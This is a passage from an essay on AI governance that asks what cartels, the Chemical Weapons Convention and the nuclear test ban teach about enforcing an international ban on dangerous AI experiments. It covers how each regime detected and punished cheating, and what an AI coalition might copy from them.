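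Companies that made citric acid, an ingredient in soft drinks, used a more mechanical system from 1991 to 1995. Senior executives set the broad terms, and their subordinates exchanged sales figures every month and compared totals at the end of the year. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from one that had sold less. This compensated the injured firm without suspending the agreement. The US Justice Department prosecuted the companies, whose customers included Coca-Cola, Mars and Procter & Gamble.

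### OPEC and its largest member

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) should be a closer parallel to an AI ban, because its members are sovereign states. It sets their production quotas but cannot force them to comply. Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their survey because governments have goals besides profit, such as political influence. Those goals make OPEC harder to analyse as a business, but they also make it more like a coalition of states trying to ban dangerous AI experiments.

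*The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan, 2014) found that OPEC members exceeded their quotas 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009. Colgan concludes from four statistical tests that OPEC has little or no effect on how much oil its members produce. Colgan calls the belief that OPEC is a cartel a "rational myth", which survives because it brings the members political benefits.

Michael Levi, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that the cheating figure is weak evidence by itself, as Colgan acknowledges, because ministers who expect everyone to pump a little too much can set lower quotas to allow for it. Levi was more persuaded by another of the tests, which shows that quotas explain very little of the monthly change in members' output. In a reply published in Levi and Colgan's *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan put the claim more carefully, saying that there is a lack of good evidence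 that OPEC is a cartel.

Some evidence points the other way. *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017) uses data on the world oil market from 1970 to 2014 to measure how much cheap oil stayed in the ground while costlier wells elsewhere kept pumping. It attributes between $105 billion and $163 billion of this waste to OPEC's market power.

The two findings may be compatible. Colgan does not deny that individual members can influence the price, and Saudi Arabia is large enough to do so alone. It offset much of the other members' overproduction by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to roughly 3.5 million in 1985. It then raised production, and the price of oil roughly halved in 1986. Saudi Arabia acted like the powerful state in Thompson's model, bearing the burden of enforcement by itself. But it tolerated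 cheating for years before it acted, and the punishment also reduced its own revenues.

OPEC now coordinates with Russia and other producers in a larger group called OPEC+. Seven countries in that group (Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman) agreed on 1 November to leave their production targets unchanged for December, according to Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, which had set targets with them in 2025, was not among them. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

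Compliance with OPEC+ output targets looks excellent in 2026 because of the war with Iran. The war has disrupted exports for months, and most Gulf members are still pumping well below their targets, as MEED reported in *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). Nobody can tell how well they would comply if they could sell all the oil they wanted.

OPEC+ members are having trouble agreeing on their next quotas. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) describes how Iraq held up an assessment of production capacity at a meeting on 29 November. A country with a higher assessed capacity can claim a higher quota, so members have a reason to dispute the assessment. Waters, in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*, reports that the group postponed its decision on future quotas until June 2027 and extended the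 current ones for three months. Bargaining problems like this broke up many private cartels. An AI coalition could have the same trouble if it gave each country a compute allowance based on the chips it already owned. A ban that applied equally to every country would at least leave less to negotiate.

### Was anybody in charge?

Many durable cartels were more centralised than a simple agreement between firms. In seven of the 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined, firms sold their output through a joint sales agency. Because the agency set prices, members could hardly give secret discounts. Most of these seven cartels were among the more successful ones. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a set of jointly run data centres that handled every large training run.

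The statistics on sales agencies are less clear. One study of American export cartels found that those with a single sales agent were less likely to fail, but in the same data their median life was about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 for cartels whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many of the cartels whose members shipped separately were never fixing prices, so they had little to disagree about.

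Other cartels centralised only information. European cartonboard makers sent regular reports on orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company, which sent back combined totals. Trade associations did similar work and were involved in roughly a quarter to a half of the cartels in American samples. An association or a government always helped to run modern international cartels with more than about half a dozen members. Japanese export cartels with their government's active support lasted ten years on average, the longest average in any of the large samples.

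The record of cartels gives little reason to think that goodwill and occasional threats could sustain a ban, but it also falls well short of showing that a ban needs a single controller. Successful cartels mostly centralised the gathering of evidence, and sometimes sales, without giving anyone the power to force members to obey. A sales agency or auditor had only the powers that members gave it, and it could not stop a firm from leaving.

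A dominant member comes closer to being a controller, but smaller members can do little if it breaks the rules. No other member of OPEC could discipline Saudi Arabia, which could discipline all of them. An AI coalition would have at least two dominant members.

### Where the comparison stops

A cartel's success attracts competitors. Before the Sugar Institute, foreign refined sugar made up less than half a per cent of American consumption. Its share rose to 6 per cent in the Institute's first year and to almost 15 per cent by 1933. An AI ban would also make the forbidden work more tempting to outsiders, since whoever did it would have no competitors. But cartels last longer where it is hard for newcomers to enter, and very few countries can get enough advanced chips for the largest training runs.

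Illegal cartels have to hide from competition authorities. Levenstein and Suslow found that international cartels became significantly more likely to break up after 1995, when those authorities began pursuing them harder. Governments that banned an AI experiment could openly hire inspectors, keep records and publish their findings. In this respect, a coalition of states could probably do better than the history of cartels suggests.

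The comparison also makes AI bans look much easier to enforce than they would be, because cheating in a cartel is usually gradual and no single breach is fatal. A few secret discounts take a few customers from a rival, who can investigate for a month and then forgive the cheating. Citric acid producers could even reverse a year of overselling with a year of purchases, but a catastrophic training run could not be reversed.

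Firms can also fail and try again. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and the cartel they set up in 1906 lasted fifty years. An AI coalition could get some of the same practice by capping training runs well below the level it believed to be dangerous. The first violations might then be small enough to survive, and members could find out how well their inspectors and penalties worked before a breach became catastrophic.

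## Has the ban on chemical weapons held against states that cheat?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most thorough organisations that governments have built to monitor one another. The convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Israel signed but never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of gas in war and provided no inspectors.

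The members jointly run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its professional staff, the Technical Secretariat, carry out inspections. An Executive Council of 41 elected states supervises the Secretariat, and all the members meet once a year as a Conference. The convention therefore gives one body the job of detecting violations, but mostly leaves it to member states to judge them by vote. The OPCW has no means of using force.

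### Declarations, inspections and votes

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon counts, whether or not it appears on an official list, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but banned as a weapon. Inspectors use the lists, called schedules, mainly to decide where to look. Schedule 1 covers substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses.

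A ban on AI experiments could copy this arrangement. A limit on compute would give inspectors something to measure, and a general ban on trying to build superintelligence would cover any method the limit missed.

A state that joins must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and inspectors check the declaration and watch the destruction. Members also declare civilian chemical plants, which inspectors visit to check that nobody is diverting their products. Inspectors made 200 such visits in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They planned 210 for 2026, but the Director-General warned that rising costs and restrictions in several countries might keep them from finishing.

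Routine inspectors go only to places that a government has declared. But any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Council can stop an abusive request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may shield secrets unrelated to the convention, and it can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country.

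No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Article IX of the convention encourages members to try consultation first, and they have always either gone no further than that or acted outside the treaty. The OPCW (2025) has still kept preparing for one because its members have repeatedly asked it to be ready.

A government that suspects another state of cheating has several reasons not to request a surprise inspection. The request would start a diplomatic quarrel and might expose the government's intelligence sources. If the inspectors found nothing, the government would also have helped to clear a state that it still believed was cheating. This is the sanctioners' dilemma at an earlier stage. An AI coalition that wanted surprise inspections would do better to let its inspectorate choose some sites at random, so that no government had to make an accusation first.

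The Executive Council decides most substantive questions by a two-thirds majority, and no state has a veto. It can ask a violator to correct the violation. The Conference can suspend a member's rights and recommend that the other members take collective action. In especially serious cases, either body can refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Compulsory sanctions can therefore come only from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

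### What the members destroyed

Members have declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of the whole declared stockpile, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). Russia and the United States had held more than nine tenths of it. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven, but they did so openly and under inspection. Japan is still recovering and destroying munitions that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

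Governments destroyed a large quantity of chemical weapons even though nobody could force them to. India, for example, had denied having any before it joined the treaty, then declared about a thousand tonnes and destroyed them by 2009. But the total destroyed includes only weapons that governments chose to declare.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, sarin rockets killed hundreds of people, by some counts more than 1,400, in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to bomb Syria. Syria then agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons, under pressure from the United States and from Syria's ally Russia (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026).

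The Security Council endorsed the deal. Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them had been shipped out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. One powerful state made the threat, as in Thompson's model of sanctions, and the OPCW gave Syria a way to comply that everyone could verify. Russia also mattered because it could pressure Assad in ways his enemies could not.

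But the attacks continued. Witnesses were reporting chlorine bombs by April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had been shipped. Government forces used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). In *Nowhere to Hide*, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) counted 336 chemical attacks during the war, attributed 98 per cent to the government, and dated about nine in ten to the period after Ghouta. Inspectors could not simply remove Syria's chlorine, because the country needed it to treat drinking water.

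In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to establish who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators blamed the government for several attacks, including the one on Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed every attempt to extend their mandate in October and November 2017, and the investigation ended. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions on Syria that February, although the Council had said in 2013 that it would punish violations of the deal.

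OPCW members then took over the job, voting 82 to 24 in June 2018 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW could not compel anyone, but it continued the work while the UN Security Council, the body with the greatest legal power, was deadlocked. This is a strong reason for an AI coalition not to let violations be judged by any body in which a suspect or its protector has a veto.

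The new investigators worked slowly. In their fifth report, published in January 2026, they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurised cylinder that injured 35 people at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The finding came more than nine years after the attack, and Assad had kept the team out of Syria for most of that time.

A few governments had punished Syria much sooner. The United States fired missiles at an air base days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and in April 2018 it bombed three sites together with Britain and France in response to Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, which would have put less strain on international law and at last tested the procedure. An inspection seems unlikely to have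 restrained a government that had been deceiving inspectors for four years.

The air strikes did not clearly restrain the Syrian government either. Chemical attacks continued after the 2017 strike. They became rarer after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government was winning the war and had less need of them.

In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. No member had received this penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", which is fair, because a government fighting to survive could easily do without a vote in the OPCW.

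### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Assad had declared 26 sites. By March 2026 the OPCW believed that more than 100 others might have been involved in his chemical weapons programme. Since 2014 it had identified 26 issues with Syria's declarations, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions, and had resolved only seven.

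The UN's senior disarmament official told the Security Council that in May 2026 a team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Syria declared them in June. The UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) reports that the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, and that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions the OPCW had seen destroyed since 2014. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) explains that weapons in this category are unfilled, so the operation removed the means of delivering poison rather than poison itself. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation in November.

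Inspectors reported for a decade that they could not confirm that Assad's declaration of his chemical weapons was accurate and complete. They knew he was hiding something, but they could not search Syria without his permission, and the states that might have forced him to allow it were divided. An AI inspectorate could likewise find that a country's chips and electricity use did not match what it had declared, yet be unable to enter the suspected site.

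Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from Assad's old programme told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders, possibly chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo. The area was unsafe, so inspectors postponed their visit and asked the authorities to guard the cylinders. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, they were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had taken the cylinders away on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders, and the government promised to investigate.

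Chemical weapons leave traces. At another undeclared site, a sample from August 2025 tested positive for a warfare agent, eight months after Assad fled. A laboratory that deleted a forbidden AI model and its records might leave inspectors much less to find.

### Russia, Ukraine and Sudan

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. In March 2018 somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison Sergei Skripal, a Russian former spy living in Salisbury, and his daughter. Both survived, and more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats in response. That July, Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that had contained the poison. In December 2025 a British public inquiry found Russia responsible for her death. Russia denies involvement.

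The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020 and died in prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* quotes the British Foreign Secretary's view that only Russia had the "means, motivation and opportunity" to use it. Russia rejects this accusation too.

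Epibatidine is not on the convention's lists, but the OPCW's Director-General replied to the five governments that using any toxic chemical to kill someone breaks the rule. Because the convention defines weapons by purpose, it covered an unlisted poison, as its drafters had hoped. A compute ceiling alone might have allowed an equally unexpected method of building a dangerous AI.

The main allegations in Ukraine concern CS, a common tear gas. Police may use it, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare, partly because it can drive soldiers out of trenches and into gunfire. Ukraine has reported more than 11,000 Russian uses of toxic chemicals since 2022, according to Britain's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. Russia has also made accusations.

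The OPCW confirmed the tear gas CS in battlefield samples three times. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and the OPCW checked that nobody had tampered with them. But Ukraine had asked only for the chemical to be identified, so the OPCW did not say who had released it. The ban lets police use tear gas, but the OPCW cannot check that police stocks stay with the police, because members do not have to accept regular inspections of them. An AI ban that exempts safety research or national security would need a way to check that the exemption is not misused.

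The 2018 vote allows the OPCW to name perpetrators only in Syria. In any other country, its members must first agree to set up an investigation. The United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons during the civil war and imposed sanctions in 2025. The OPCW's Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in Sudan, and that it had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more. Sudan had promised its own investigation, but Britain was still asking it to publish the results.

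OPCW members have penalised Russia without a formal verdict by voting it off the Executive Council. On 24 November 2026 Russia lost its fourth election in a row, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (*Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*). China objects to the growing use of votes at the OPCW and wants a return to consensus, according to China Daily (2025). Members were probably right to abandon consensus, because it would let any suspected state block action against itself. But losing a committee seat is a minor penalty for a country at war, and Russia can veto any sanctions in the Security Council.

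### Did the ban ask for much?

Few governments have broken the convention. Apart from Syria and Britain, the OPCW's list of recent documented cases includes Iraq and Malaysia. In Iraq, mustard gas was used by Islamic State, a non-state group. In Malaysia, attackers used a nerve agent to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and suspicion falls on North Korea, which is outside the convention. Even counting the allegations from Ukraine and Sudan, this looks like a good record for 193 members, many of which could make simple chemical weapons.

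In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated the terms to suit themselves and because following an agreed rule is easier than reconsidering it every time. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time governments need to make the required changes. They say a treaty body should concentrate on openness, practical help and settling disputes, because sanctions are expensive and seldom used.

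In much of the convention's history, states have fallen short because complying was difficult. The United States and Russia were late in destroying their stockpiles because destroying nerve agents safely is slow and difficult, and Western governments helped to pay for the Russian destruction plants. Syria's new government says that it lacks the resources and expertise to clear up Assad's programme alone, and the OPCW agrees, so threatening it would achieve little.

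*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) questions this kind of evidence, arguing that states may comply so often because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. The paper calls a treaty deep if it requires its members to act very differently from how they otherwise would. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring them takes a stronger threat of punishment. A high rate of compliance with shallow treaties is therefore not evidence that deep ones can manage without enforcement.

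The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows the size of this effect. If d = 0.9, mutual compliance is worth 3 and mutual cheating is worth 1, the chance of detection needed for a ban to hold depends on what a state gets by cheating while the others comply.

| Payoff from cheating alone | Chance of detection needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 21 | 100% |

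The more valuable the banned thing is, the better inspection must be, from almost none for something nearly useless to almost perfect for something very valuable. These figures also assume that when cheating is detected, the others stop cooperating and the cheat is significantly worse off. Syria was caught cheating repeatedly, but for years Assad faced few consequences.

For the states with the largest stockpiles, chemical weapons were probably near the top of this table. Gas caused only about one per cent of military deaths in the First World War. Its effect depended on the wind, and masks protected soldiers fairly well. By the 1990s the United States and Russia also had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to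 stop production. The convention was therefore only part of the reason the United States gave up its chemical weapons, since the American government had largely decided to do so already.

The states that cheated had more use for chemical weapons than the states that complied. Gas is still effective against people without masks, as Iraq showed against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. Assad was short of troops and wanted to drive civilians and fighters out of towns. Chlorine suited this aim because it sinks into the cellars where people shelter from bombs. A rare poison is useful to an assassin because it is hard to trace. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern, in which states comply when they would gain little by cheating and some cheat when they would gain more.

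Their argument does not explain everything. India gave up a secret stockpile, and chemical companies in dozens of countries accept inspections they would otherwise have refused. A treaty may also lower the value of cheating over time. Once armies have closed their gas factories and stopped training for gas warfare, going back is expensive, and a government that does so faces more outrage than it would have in 1916. The ban may therefore have caused some of the weakness of chemical weapons today. We cannot tell how much from compliance figures, because nobody can observe the same states without the treaty.

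A ban on experiments leading to superintelligence would be much deeper than the ban on chemical weapons. Governments that expect such a system to bring lasting military and economic dominance would be near the bottom of the table, where the methods of Chayes and Chayes could help honest members but would not stop one determined to cheat. Armies had also learned from experience that gas was often disappointing, whereas governments would have to give up superintelligence without having tried it. The ban would need less enforcement if governments feared the experiment itself, as in the stag hunt.

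## How has the ban on nuclear tests lasted without entering into force?

Of the activities that states have agreed to ban, nuclear testing is the most similar to a dangerous AI experiment. Engineers explode a device to find out whether its design works, much as AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size and for any purpose. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, and its inspectors have no right to carry out inspections. Yet only three countries have openly tested since 1996, and none has done so since 2017.

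### From a partial ban to a complete one

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first stopped testing in late 1958, while they negotiated a treaty, with no inspections and no written agreement to stop. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. By the end of October it had set off the largest bomb ever made. Soviet engineers must have prepared for months during the pause, and the United States and Britain got almost no warning.

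The negotiators wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. The United States asked for at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. In 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own aircraft and satellites, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but it barely slowed the development of weapons. The United States conducted more than half of all its tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground. France and China never joined. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

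In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT and about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they would respect the limit from 1976, although neither ratified the treaty until 1990.

Talks on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994. By then the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had conducted their last tests. France and China strained the negotiations by announcing that they needed a few more tests, as Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later*. France carried out six despite protests and boycotts around the world, and China finished on 29 July 1996. The talks required consensus, which India blocked, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September.

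| State | Tests before the 1996 treaty | Tests since |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 0 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 715 | 0 |
| France | 210 | 0 |
| Britain | 45 | 0 |
| China | 45 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 2,046 | 10 |

States conducted about 40 nuclear tests a year in the half century before the treaty and have averaged one every three years since. The table leaves out alleged tests and counts simultaneous explosions at one site as a single test.

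### Forty-four keys to one lock

The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Altogether 188 states have signed, and Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported in September 2026 that a 179th state had recently ratified. But nine of the 44 have no ratification in effect. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not.

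The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, or that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, a step President Putin described as mirroring the American position. Russia remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations.

Several governments had insisted on the strict clause because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan or Israel stayed free to test. The same worry would arise in an AI coalition, whose members might refuse to stop unless every capable rival stopped too. But a clause like this lets any one rival keep the whole agreement from taking legal force. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in about four years. An AI treaty could require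 the two or three leading powers to ratify and let other countries join later.

The treaty still has some effect. General treaty law forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify. Signatories also pay for a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the future organisation, which already runs the monitoring network. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington campaign group, says in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the network works better than the negotiators envisaged. But The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

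Because the treaty is not in force, its members cannot yet request on-site inspections. Once it is, any member will be able to request one, but at least 30 of the 51 states on an executive council will have to approve it. Under the chemical weapons ban, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The nuclear rule protects states better against frivolous requests, but it would also let a suspected state's allies and a few undecided governments block a serious one.

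For now, the inspectors can only rehearse. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts used some 150 tonnes of equipment to search part of the Namibian desert for evidence of an imaginary explosion, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Some played the inspectors, and others played officials of the accused country and of the governments that requested the search. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Kommersant during the exercise that Russian experts were taking part.

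### How to hear a bomb

The finished network will have 337 facilities. Its 170 seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. Another 60 record infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, and 11 detect sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that a few stations are enough. The last 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and many of these also test for xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground explosion. Sixteen laboratories analyse the samples. Seismic stations are the most useful for detecting underground tests, but only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear.

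Seismologists can usually tell a large explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces more sideways shaking and stronger waves along the surface. To estimate the size of an explosion, they use a formula of this kind, where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

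The constant a depends on the local rock. In old, hard rock it is about 4.45, so a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 4.45 and a 150-kiloton test about 6.1. A tenfold increase in yield adds only 0.75 to the magnitude, so a small error in magnitude leads to a large error in the estimated yield.

The CTBTO says its network can detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more, equivalent to magnitude 4.2 by the formula. In many regions it detects much smaller events. But earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude, and mining blasts become more common too, so analysts have more signals to examine and less information about each.

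A state could also muffle a test by exploding the device in a large underground chamber, where the air absorbs much of the shock. Engineers normally pack the device tightly against the rock, which carries most of the shock to distant sensors. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, compares muffling a test to making an aircraft look smaller on radar with stealth technology (NNSA (2026)). In 1966 American scientists exploded a small device in a cavity that an earlier test had made in Mississippi salt, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than for a tightly packed explosion of the same size. That reduction lowers the seismic magnitude by about 1.85, so a one-kiloton test could register as only magnitude 2.6.

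That degree of muffling is hard to achieve. To muffle a one-kiloton explosion, a state would need a chamber roughly 50 metres across and hundreds of metres underground. It would have to dig the chamber and remove the rock without satellites detecting the work, and then keep radioactive gas from leaking. This becomes less practical as the bomb gets larger, so the network constrains powerful new designs much better than tiny experiments.

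North Korea's six nuclear tests have been the network's only real trials since Pakistan's last test. It detected all six, including the first, when many stations were still unfinished. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula for hard rock.

| Date of North Korean test | Magnitude recorded by the network | Approximate yield from the formula, in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
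| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 |

Other estimates for the first five tests are often two or three times higher, partly because North Korea set them off deep inside a mountain, which weakens the signal. The evidence from the air was less consistent. A station in northern Canada detected xenon two weeks after the 2006 test, and a Japanese station did so 55 days after the 2013 test, but no station found any after the 2009 test. North Korea announced all six tests, so nobody had to prove they had happened. A government that denied testing could have pointed to the lack of xenon in 2009, though few seismologists would have believed the denial.

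### The Soviet cheating that probably never happened

The 150-kiloton limit caused one of the longest compliance disputes of the Cold War. American analysts repeatedly estimated that Soviet explosions at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, exceeded it. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments over Soviet cheating stalled the threshold treaty in the Senate.

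Much of the trouble came from the constant a. The United States had learned to convert magnitude into yield mainly from its own tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground is hot and weakens seismic waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is older and colder and carries them much better, so an explosion there has a magnitude around 0.4 higher than one of equal yield in Nevada. Suppose the Soviet Union tested at the 150-kiloton limit, with a magnitude of 6.1. An analyst who used a Nevada constant of 4.05 would calculate a yield of about 500 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

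American seismologists knew about this problem in the 1970s, and the government allowed for part of it, but the seismologists disagreed about how large the correction should be. The seismic estimates also had random error. The government put their uncertainty at a factor of two, so a test that looked like 150 kilotons could have been anything from 75 to 300. Even with the right correction, a state that always tested exactly at the limit would appear to exceed it about half the time.

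The evidence gradually moved in the Soviet Union's favour. In 1986 the CIA revised its method for estimating the yields of Soviet tests and lowered its estimates. That year the Soviet Academy of Sciences also let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers near Semipalatinsk. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

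Reagan and Gorbachev had meanwhile agreed to measure a test together at each side's site. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for another on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments timed how fast the cable got shorter. Scientists could calculate the yield from the shock wave's speed without knowing how the surrounding region carried seismic waves.

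This Joint Verification Experiment gave seismologists a Soviet explosion whose yield both governments had measured on site and whose magnitude stations around the world had recorded. The result supported the view that earlier yield estimates had been too high. But one explosion cannot calibrate a whole test site, and the Reagan administration still preferred on-site measurements. In 1990 the two sides added a protocol that allowed such measurements for larger tests, and the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0.

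For years, then, the United States inferred probable cheating from a misunderstanding about geology. In Green and Porter's model of cartels, bad luck causes false alarms at random. A wrong constant does more damage because it repeatedly makes an innocent state look guilty, and each new estimate seems to confirm the last. An outsider who estimated a training run's compute from a data centre's electricity use could make the same mistake by assuming that the chips were more efficient than they were. AI powers could copy the 1988 remedy by each hosting a harmless, agreed training run while the other side's inspectors compared their estimates with the true figure.

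Another false alarm, in August 1997, ended sooner. American officials suspected that Russia had conducted a nuclear test near its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, but seismologists traced the signal to a small earthquake under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. Within three months the US government accepted that the event had not been a nuclear explosion. Stations in several countries had recorded it, so independent scientists could check the accusation.

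### The accusation against China

The current dispute is about much smaller explosions. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but according to the Arms Control Association, the five powers that tested before 1968 all understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. They may still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as no such reaction starts. Since 2019, the United States has accused Russia of violating this limit with very low-yield tests, which Russia denies.

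On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear up whether he meant explosions or missile launches. Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia have both threatened to resume testing, but neither has announced a nuclear explosion since.

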